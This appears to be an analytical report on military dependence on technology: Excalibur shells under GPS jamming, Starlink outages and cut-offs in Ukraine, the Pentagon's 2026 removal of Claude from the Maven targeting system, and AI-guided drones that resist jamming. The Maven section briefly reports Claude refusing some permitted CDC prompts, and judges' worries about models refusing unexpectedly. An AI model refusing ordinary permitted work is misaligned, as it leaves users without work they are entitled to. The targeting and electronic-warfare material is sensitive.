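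GPS signals are very weak, so a transmitter near the front can easily overpower them. A jammer drowns them in noise, while a spoofer sends a false signal that makes the receiver miscalculate its position. Either can cause a shell to miss, and the gun crew may find it hard to tell whether interference or bad coordinates were to blame. Watling and Sylvia therefore want soldiers to train routinely under electronic attack so they learn to recognize it.

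The exact size of the fall is uncertain. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the hit rate at over 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later. These figures count only shells that observers saw land. According to the assessments, the precise rate is unclear because Ukraine fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period and many of them landed unobserved. Some guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less accurate, and nobody has explained why.

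It is also unclear how quickly the shell's accuracy fell. Patt, in *Too Critical to Fail*, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that it dropped from 70% to 6% after six weeks. Those six weeks can't have begun with the shell's first use in Ukraine, because gunners were firing it successfully early in the war, and the article *Electronic warfare* (2023) dates the change to March 2023, after which weeks passed without a confirmed hit. They might cover the steepest part of the decline.

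### What Ukraine used instead

The fallback for Excalibur was the ordinary unguided shell, which the same howitzers fire. Ukrainian gunners had never stopped using unguided shells, and by the time the United States stopped supplying Excalibur in late 2023, they had largely gone back to them, partly because Excalibur needed time-consuming calculations and programming.

The crews gave up precision when they returned to ordinary shells, which take many rounds to hit a target even when the gunners know exactly where it is. Trucks have to bring all those rounds to the gun, and the crew has to stay longer in a place where the enemy may find it. But Excalibur had also come to need many rounds. As its hit rate fell from 70% to 6%, the number of shells needed for each hit rose from about 1.4 to about 17. Excalibur shells were also expensive and slow to prepare, so there was little reason to keep using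 them.

Ukraine was probably no worse off than if it had never received Excalibur. The Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 of the shells, fired over nine months, or about 11 a day. Even if the study left some out, that is too few for an army to reorganize its artillery around. A richer army might have bought fewer ordinary shells because it expected the guided ones to hit, and it could then have run out of shells when those missed.

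*1+1 ≠ 2*, a paper on the limits of digital warfare, argues that NATO has bet heavily on precision and networks and should keep its analogue skills. It also cites warnings that American ammunition stocks are too small for a modern war, but it attributes the shortage to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The shortage is therefore not evidence that guided weapons led anyone to buy too little ammunition.

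For other weapons, Ukraine tried three sorts of fix:

- **Better guidance.** JDAM bombs, which aircraft drop, began missing within weeks of their introduction in February 2023, by anything from 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. An improved version arrived in May, but Russia strengthened its jamming and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. It was still above 60% for much of the year. Britain's Storm Shadow missile suffered less because it also navigates by matching the terrain below it to a stored map.
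- **Less guidance.** In January 2024 Ukraine's command asked for M26 rockets, which have no guidance to jam and scatter small bombs over a wide area. They can't do every job of a guided rocket. One official complained that an error of ten metres was enough to put a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge in the water.
- **Different tactics.** Crews used drones to destroy known jammers before firing guided rockets from HIMARS launchers. This sometimes worked, but it turned one mission into two.

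One Ukrainian official told the Post that HIMARS had become "completely ineffective", although Kyiv still considered its rockets effective. Officials expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to lose their effectiveness within a year. AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery* reports that a US Army official has used the Excalibur case to argue for faster software updates. The JDAM record partly supports that argument, since the update helped but Russia countered it within about two months.

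### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Starlink gives Ukrainian units a fast internet connection almost anywhere. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites an estimate that the country had around 160,000 terminals by early 2025. Units use them to share intelligence, watch live video from drones and correct artillery fire. One artilleryman said that live video let his unit start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, somebody has to pass on the coordinates, which is slower and less accurate.

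Starlink failed worldwide on the evening of 24 July 2025. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that it was down along the entire front. Service returned by about 1:05 a.m. NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025) quotes a SpaceX vice president who attributed the outage to a failure of the internal software that runs the core network.

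Drone units delayed some missions, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). Others flew without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, Brovdi said in Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. Using strike drones this way is a fallback, but it ties up weapons the unit could have used for attacks.

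Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that combines video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". That may be true of the centralized command he works on, but in Brovdi's account, units kept flying. Both men wanted alternatives to Starlink, and Dmitriev wanted local systems that don't need the internet.

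Reuters reported no Russian advance during the outage, but this is weak evidence that Ukraine could manage without Starlink. Ukrainian officials said Russian troops were also widely using the service, so those troops probably lost it too. The Russians also could not have known it would fail, and two and a half hours late at night left little time to organize an attack.

### The Russian cut-off of February 2026

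Russia could not buy Starlink officially, so its troops used terminals obtained through unofficial channels. By late 2025 they were also mounting the terminals on drones, which let operators steer by live video and hit targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front, according to The Insider. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Rubikon, a special drone unit, used these drones against moving vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in the western Donbas.

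By 31 January 2026, Starlink terminals in Ukraine had stopped working above 90 km/h, a limit aimed at the drones. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister announced that Starlink would disconnect every unregistered terminal. Kolomychenko (2026) writes that owners had to register through DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, or Diia. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026) dates the disconnection to 5 February and reports that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

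For several days Russian units had to use mainly traditional communications. On 9 February Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own terminals, which connect through the Yamal and Express satellites. For its drones, Russia relied more on mesh networks, in which each radio relays signals for the others. Beskrestnov had no obvious reason to exaggerate Russia's recovery, so his account is fairly credible. It remained unclear how well these substitutes would work.

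Ukraine attacked in the eastern part of the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February, and its forces retook 201 square kilometres over five days in the following week. That figure comes from an AFP analysis of maps by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, which Ground News summarizes in *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances*. ISW thought Ukraine had probably taken advantage of the Russians' communication problems, and a NATO official also attributed the gains partly to the Starlink cut-off.

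The broader effect on Russia is harder to establish, because most of the numbers come from Ukraine:

| Ukrainian claim | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| Russia lost half its offensive capacity | The BBC said it was still early to judge |
| Daily clashes fell from 180–200 to 130–160 | Ukraine's own general staff does the counting |
| Assaults declined for three to four days | This comes from commanders on one part of the front |
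| Almost all Russian front-line coordination had used Starlink | This is one expert's estimate |

The first claim comes from a Ukrainian quoted in the BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, and the clash counts come from Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*. The expert is Oleksandr Kovalenko, whose estimate appears in Euromaidan Press's *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). The clash counts imply a fall of about a quarter, which is large but well short of half.

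From 9 February the Russians also had trouble with Telegram, the messaging app, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Russian military bloggers blamed poor coordination on the Starlink and Telegram problems together. OSW records Russian advances in the same week near Sloviansk, around Lyman and in Kostiantynivka, so the army as a whole could still attack.

The loss of Starlink should have damaged Rubikon's deep strikes most. ISW predicted this on 6 February, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Russian strikes likely to slow* (2026). After the block, Rubikon kept publishing videos of its strikes but stopped naming the places it had hit, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX's Starlink block is already disrupting Russia's elite drone unit as predicted*. This may mean that it was hitting fewer distant targets or that it had just become more secretive.

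The Russian army may have been weaker in those days than if it had never used Starlink. It began delivering its own terminals in large numbers only four days after the cut-off, which suggests that the equipment existed but that units hadn't wanted it while they had something better. An army without Starlink would have needed those terminals much earlier, and by February 2026 its soldiers would have known how to use them. The invented headquarters lost its fallback in much the same way. But the disadvantage may have lasted only a week or two, and Russia had benefited from Starlink for much longer. Kolomychenko judged that Russia could replace both Starlink and Telegram.

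### The speed limit on Ukrainian drones

Ukraine then had a similar problem. Its drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. Meduza reports that on 14 October 2026 the drones began losing their connection above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again.

Ukrainian officials spent two days phoning Washington for an explanation, so Kyiv had apparently received none beforehand. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes the order to the White House, citing two American officials and one Western official. A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request.

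According to figures Kuragina cites from Oko Gora, an open-source research project, recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. One day is a short sample, and commanders may have held drones back until they understood the problem. But the drop is consistent with other evidence. Slower drones are easier to shoot down, and one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of them on the first night.

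The limits ended on 24 October, but by 12 November they were back along the front line and over occupied territory. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) quotes two Ukrainian military sources who described heavy drone losses and cancelled missions in late November. President Volodymyr Zelensky says the limits keep interceptor drones from catching Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The cause was still in dispute in early December, according to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026). Elon Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue.

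On the worst day measured, Ukraine still recorded 29% of its usual hits on Russian vehicles. Some of those hits may not have depended on Starshield, but the figure is not evidence that Ukraine had become worse at these strikes than if it had never had the service. It had expanded them far behind the front only since the spring, with Starshield's help.

Ukraine's positions on the ground are a bigger worry. Axe (2026) writes in *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* that the operation retook 277 square kilometres north of Lyman, and that the drones now defending the line there depend on the restricted link. If commanders put troops there because they assumed drones would protect them, those troops could be in more danger than if they had never advanced. But Ukraine also gained the ground, and a commander who sees the danger in time can pull back.

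Ukraine has no full substitute for Starlink. Kuragina estimates that an independent satellite network would take years to build, and thinks the most realistic option is to combine other communication channels with drones that can fly more of the mission on their own.

### Why length and warning matter

Switching to a substitute takes time, so much of the damage happens after the service is lost and before the substitute is ready. Suppose an army needs ten days to switch. If it has three days' warning, it goes seven days without either. If the service returns after two and a half hours, the gap lasts only that long, regardless of how good the substitute would have been.

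A long partial loss can do more harm than a short total one. Losing 30% of an army's activity for seven days removes the equivalent of 2.1 full days of activity. Losing all activity for two and a half hours removes about a tenth of a day, or one-twentieth as much. This calculation gives every hour equal weight, but hours often differ in importance. On 7 October, Hamas needed Israel's defence to be confused for only one morning, because it had an attack ready.

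It therefore matters who is warned of an outage. Nobody was warned of the one in July 2025, so Russia couldn't prepare an attack to coincide with it. Ukraine had asked for the February 2026 cut-off and could plan around it. The Russians had several days' notice too, since the first speed limit and the registration rule were public, but they don't seem to have had enough substitutes in place. Ukrainian users spent those three days registering their terminals, which is much quicker than re-equipping an army.

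An outage is also harder to plan for when its length is unknown. Ukrainian drone units could have saved their best drones and waited if they had known the October limit would last ten days, or started rebuilding the drones around another link if they had known it was permanent. Instead, the limit changed from day to day, ended, and came back. One brigade said its units had to keep testing how fast they could fly without losing contact.

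Excalibur's decline was slower, which gave gunners time to go back to ordinary shells. But a gradual decline is easy to misread, particularly if some shells have always missed.

### Which lessons apply to AI

AI that runs on remote servers needs a connection, so a unit at the front could lose it just as Ukrainian units lost their video. A software fault at the supplier could also cut off every user at once, as happened with Starlink in July 2025. A supplier or government can also restrict access selectively. In Ukraine, the restrictions on Starlink depended on a terminal's registration, speed and location, and an AI service could similarly limit who uses it and for what. A spare radio would not help a unit get around those limits.

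Jamming is less of a threat to a headquarters far from the front that reaches its servers by cable. A military can also run some AI models on its own computers, with the supplier's permission, but it can't keep a local backup of a satellite network. A local copy of a model would have kept working through the July outage, although it might be smaller or older than the one on the servers. It would still need the latest intelligence, which may arrive over the same broken link.

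Replacing an AI model is also harder than replacing a satellite network. A second network carries the same video as the first, but a second model may rank the same targets differently, and staff would have to learn its typical mistakes while using it. A model can also fail without anyone noticing. The closest comparison from Ukraine is spoofed GPS, where the receiver still shows a position, but the wrong one.

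The biggest difference between losing Excalibur and losing an AI system may be practice. Ukrainian gunners could easily abandon the GPS-guided Excalibur shell because they were already firing ordinary shells every day. Analysts whose AI does all the routine checking wouldn't practice doing it themselves unless their commander made time for it.

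## The removal of Claude from the Maven targeting system in 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, including Claude. The Pentagon kept Claude in the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude and took about seven. Its situation was much less severe than that of Ukrainian drone units, which had no such notice when Starlink failed, but it is the best-documented case of a military losing an AI model it was using in a war.

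### What Maven does and what Claude added

Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision software draws a yellow box around each possible target in an image. A user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack and watch the result.

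Before Maven, analysts moved this information between separate systems by hand, sometimes using paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Claude was a late addition to Maven. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. With Claude, analysts could ask questions in ordinary language, search their own documents and build assistants for routine tasks. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says language models can also go through thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time.

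Claude was not connected to any weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software.

Claude could still affect which targets people looked at first. Capital Brief cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven, with Claude embedded, was ranking targets in Iran in real time. The military says commanders always make the final decision. But Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the process leading to those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

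### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in American history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had the help of more than 2,000.

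Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise. Her paper leaves out operational details and doesn't explain how anyone compared the two cells' performance. The headcounts may also cover different jobs, since the 2,000 may include support staff whose equivalents today work outside the 20-person cell. And the corps did the work in exercises, which at their most realistic involved firing live rounds at practice targets. The comparison is still good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but not of exactly how much.

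Claude did not contribute to that saving, because Probasco published the figure three months before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. If a headquarters has cut its targeting staff because of Maven, the shared map, the computer vision and the automatic routing of requests between people probably made most of the cuts possible. The Pentagon kept all three when it removed Claude.

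The soldiers in the exercises also knew the system well. When the weather changed, they noticed that an algorithm was performing worse, and they worked with its developers to improve it. That was easier with a small group of enthusiasts than it would be with Maven's current users. CSIS estimates that there are roughly 80,000 of them, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

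In a 2024 test, Maven scored 60% and human analysts scored 84%, but the test measured object recognition, so it provides little evidence about Claude. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises but gives no accuracy figure.

### How much of the pace in Iran depended on Claude

The targets US forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign included a school in a former military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Iran says the attack killed 168 children. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

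Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The table compares this pace with Manson's figures for how many targets Maven could process.

| | Targets a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What US forces could strike before Maven | about 100 | implied by CSIS |
| What Maven could process without language models | about 1,000 | GZERO Media |
| What Maven could process with language models | about 5,000 | GZERO Media |
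| What US forces struck on the first day | over 1,000 | Al-Monitor |
| What US forces struck after three weeks | 300 to 500 | Al-Monitor |

These figures suggest that Maven could have supported most of the campaign without Claude. The first day would have brought Maven close to its limit, but planners had probably prepared many of that day's targets before the war.

However, not every processed target leads to a strike, because analysts reject some candidates and commanders save others for later. If only one processed target in five led to a strike, Maven would have supported 1,000 strikes a day with language models but only about 200 without them, well below the campaign's average. The true ratio isn't public, so it's impossible to say how much the campaign would have slowed without Claude.

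### The dispute over usage limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

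The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the limits applied to broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

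On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it didn't agree, he would either ban it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. The second threat suggests he thought the Pentagon couldn't easily do without Claude, though he may only have been bargaining. He chose the ban three days later.

Two courts have since disagreed about the ban. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. But the Pentagon had also based the ban on a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in Washington. An appeals court there upheld the ban 2–1 on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

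On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. A win would not necessarily put Claude back in Maven, because even Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

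### Whether a supplier can switch off a model

Michael had justified the ban partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company gave the California court evidence that it couldn't, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test and run. Once the model is in place, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

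If Anthropic had walked away, the Pentagon's copy of Claude could have kept running. This is an important difference from Starlink, whose speed limit for Ukrainian drones changed from one day to the next. But the Pentagon would have missed out on later models, and its copy would gradually have fallen behind its rivals' models.

The judges in Washington worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which could happen without any action by the supplier, because a model can refuse a request as a result of its training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a special version with fewer restrictions, and its monitoring software could not intervene. These differences lower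 the risk of a refusal but don't rule one out.

Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander might hesitate to build a plan around a tool if its contract could rule out part of the plan. But in this case the government ended the service while the model still worked.

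### The six-month phase-out

Some civilian agencies lost Claude more suddenly than the Pentagon did, although their work was presumably less urgent than choosing targets. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

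On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Air Force Times, the Pentagon also told contractors to report how much they relied on the company, which suggests that it didn't already have a complete list.

Claude stayed in use during the war. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff started doing some of its work by hand. One official said that people were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets they had previously searched with Claude. They therefore had a working fallback for at least that task. The official called the change wasteful but did not say how much longer the work took or whether people made more mistakes.

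Replacing everything built on Claude was harder than installing a different model, which a source close to Palantir told Scientific American was simple in itself. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, along with agents they had made to sift through data. Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software.

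Each replacement also needed security approval. One contractor told Air Force Times that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said the process takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. By that estimate, a replacement for Claude would have arrived between March and September 2027.

The Pentagon was much quicker than that. Saunders may have had whole new systems in mind, and changing one model inside an approved system may need fewer checks. The Pentagon now aims to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, so it may also have rushed the approvals. If so, it may have replaced a familiar model with one whose failures it understood less well.

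Users had learned through trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Kahn worried about the change of model because she expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. The risk was greatest for the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

Some staff deliberately delayed the switch, and some were still building new workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the government's deadline. This was a reasonable gamble for one office, since a settlement would have made the effort pointless, but it left the office less ready to lose Claude on that date.

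### When Claude left Maven

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said people had still been actively using Claude to analyse data the week before. The Spanish-language version of the BBC report, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), says the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven. If the sources meant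 that work, Michael was wrong, because Claude was still in Maven at the end of September.

Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have moved Maven's standard functions by the summer while some units kept their own workflows on Claude, or the BBC's sources may have been describing the last 10%, in other systems. Michael had good reason to make the move sound quick and easy, and a contractor might know about only one office. The most likely explanation is that most of Maven moved early and some use of Claude continued, but nobody has published the records that would confirm this.

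The Pentagon finished removing Claude about a month after its deadline at the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

### Several models on one platform

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. Michael was later less confident. In remarks quoted by CSIS, he said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one supplier, and that he couldn't easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems took so much work. Other companies made good models, but the Pentagon didn't have them ready to use on those systems.

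By September, Michael was calling this reliance on one model a mistake, even apart from the dispute with Anthropic. His main concern was that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon has since made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, to use their technology on classified networks.

Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. During the phase-out, a contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Neither Michael nor the contractor offered measurements, and Michael may have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude.

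Having three suppliers protects the Pentagon only if one model can take over another's work. Michael said each model suits different missions. Suppose analysts use ChatGPT to summarize reports and Grok for quick searches. If ChatGPT fails, they can't switch to Grok for summaries until someone has rebuilt the workflow and checked the results. A backup model would need approval, access to the same data and regular use by the people who might have to switch to it.

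The models also share a platform. Palantir says its software works with many models, which protects its customers if they lose a model but not if they lose Palantir's software. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year. The more work the Pentagon moves onto Maven, the more it would lose if the platform failed. False data in Maven's feeds could also mislead all the models at once.

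Some managers are encouraging people to use AI more. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before handing it in. The rule is meant to make them learn to use AI, which is sensible if the tools are good. But a team that always follows it gets no practice at doing the whole job by hand.

### If Claude had failed without warning

The Pentagon kept using Claude during a war even after calling it a security risk, so it clearly valued the model, but this doesn't prove that it depended on it. Staff could still search data by hand, most of Maven didn't need Claude, and several companies were eager to supply a replacement. The Pentagon may have wanted six months to make the change because an immediate switch would have been inconvenient, not because its targeting would have collapsed.

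The Pentagon had also begun using the special government version of Claude only in March 2025, a year before the ban. That left little time for deskilling, and most analysts had presumably done the same work without Claude and could remember how.

A sudden failure on the first day of the Iran campaign would have been much harder to handle, because no replacement was ready on the classified networks. If Palantir and the Pentagon had needed three weeks to install another model, US forces would have spent more than half of the 38-day campaign without one. Skipping some approvals might have shortened the gap.

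By Manson's figures, Maven would have gone back to processing about 1,000 targets a day during that gap. US forces would still have been far better off than without Maven, and about as well off as if they had never added a language model to it. They would have been worse off than that only if they had planned around 5,000 targets a day or reassigned the people who used to do Claude's share of the work. There is no public evidence that they had done either.

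Maven kept running after Claude was removed, so the removal didn't test the more worrying comparison, between 20 people and 2,000. Losing the whole platform would test it.

The removal also didn't test whether anyone would notice if a model kept working but gave wrong answers. Everyone knew Claude would be removed, and it worked normally until then. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and those tests might reveal tampering. They wouldn't reveal false intelligence that an enemy planted later. That intelligence could mislead both Claude and ChatGPT, so an analyst who switched from one to the other could get the same wrong answer from both.

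## AI-guided drones that keep working when the radio link is jammed

Maven, Patriot and the Gaza barrier each gave a force something new to depend on. On small attack drones in Ukraine, AI has instead made pilots less dependent on their radio link, because it lets them finish an attack after Russian jamming has cut the link. A drone unit that refused this AI for fear of depending on it would still need the link for the whole attack, which is the more fragile method.

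### How jamming brings down a drone

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives and crash into their targets. The pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's front camera and steers by radio from up to 10 kilometres away. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) explains that, to keep costs down, the drones his Ukrainian unit flew had no compass, GPS receiver or other navigation aid. A pilot who lost the radio link could no longer see the video or steer the drone.

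Jammers can drown out this link as they do GPS signals. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), Russian troops place portable jammers, each with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, around valuable equipment. The link also weakens near the ground, where hills and buildings block the signal. A pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few seconds of an attack, when the drone most needs steering.

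Jajcay, a volunteer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025, kept count of his unit's flights. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of them. About 3% more failed because nobody had warned the unit that Ukrainian jammers would be on, and at least another 3% failed because of interference from other drones.

### What the software does and what the pilot does

The guidance comes in a small module that fits on an ordinary drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes one with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. As before, the pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target. After finding one, the pilot marks it on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm tracks the target in the video while another flies the drone towards it. Neither needs the radio link, but if the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim.

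The software has to take over before the drone comes within range of the jammer. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the current drone made by The Fourth Law flies the last 500 metres by itself, which is far enough to beat a jammer with a 300-metre radius. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that another company, NORDA Dynamics, had extended its system's range from 400 metres to 2,000 by the summer of 2025.

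The Times also describes an attack on a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a different pilot used a Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He locked it onto the building and let it steer itself. The drone lost contact on the way down but still hit an outside wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt anyone inside.

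These drones use the radio link as their main system and the AI as the fallback. Pilots get regular practice with both because they have to hand control to the AI whenever they expect jamming, not just after it starts.

Some newer drones automate more tasks. The Hornet, which has a range of over 200 kilometres, can detect targets as well as track them. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, a defence source told Janes (2026) in September, and most of the strikes used AI guidance. People still fly most drones, though. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted in July that remote human operators still flew the drones on the battlefield.

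### How much the guidance helps

Nobody appears to have published a test in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without AI guidance. The available figures come from Jajcay's count, CSIS's interviews, a Ukrainian official quoted by Reuters in The Christian Science Monitor, and a Bumblebee sales pamphlet described by DroneXL (2026).

| Who gave the figure | When | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
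|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official | July 2024 | 30–50%, but as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% (a forecast) |
| Jajcay, for his own unit | 2024–25 | 43% | none given |
| People CSIS interviewed | March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Bumblebee's maker | 2025 | none given | over 70% |

Only Jajcay explains what he counted, and his numbers can be used to roughly check the others. Out of 100 flights, 43 hit the target and exploded, about ten more hit it without exploding, and enemy jamming stopped 31. Of the 69 flights that enemy jamming didn't stop, about 53, or 77%, hit the target. If AI guidance had kept all the jammed flights going and they had done as well as the rest, 77% of all flights would have hit. The claim of 70–80% is therefore plausible if it includes hits that didn't explode, but only about 62% would have hit and exploded.

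A good unit gains less than CSIS's figures suggest. Raising the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80% means at least three times as many hits, but the same calculation for Jajcay's unit gives less than one and a half times as many. According to CSIS's interviews, highly skilled pilots have a hit rate of 30–50% without guidance, so weaker pilots probably gain the most.

Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. This fits the other evidence if a good pilot outperforms the software while the link works but does worse once it fails. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), one pilot said of a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

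Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. The guidance spread among FPV drones in 2025 and among longer-range drones in 2026. This rapid spread suggests units find it useful, but no newer hit rates appear to be public. The Hornet figure is the number of drones used, which doesn't show how many hit their targets.

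### Decoys, bad weather and painted trucks

The software needs a clear picture, and fog, rain, snow, smoke or darkness can make a target hard to recognize. Drones also have room only for small computers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the best object-detection models for such computers perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Even a drone that locks on to its target may not destroy it. CSIS found that drones using this guidance would usually hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

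Bad weather affects ordinary drones as well, so a force without AI would have the same trouble. In October and November 2025, Ukrainian soldiers near Pokrovsk said cloud and rain limited their drone flights and let Russian troops slip through in larger groups, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*.

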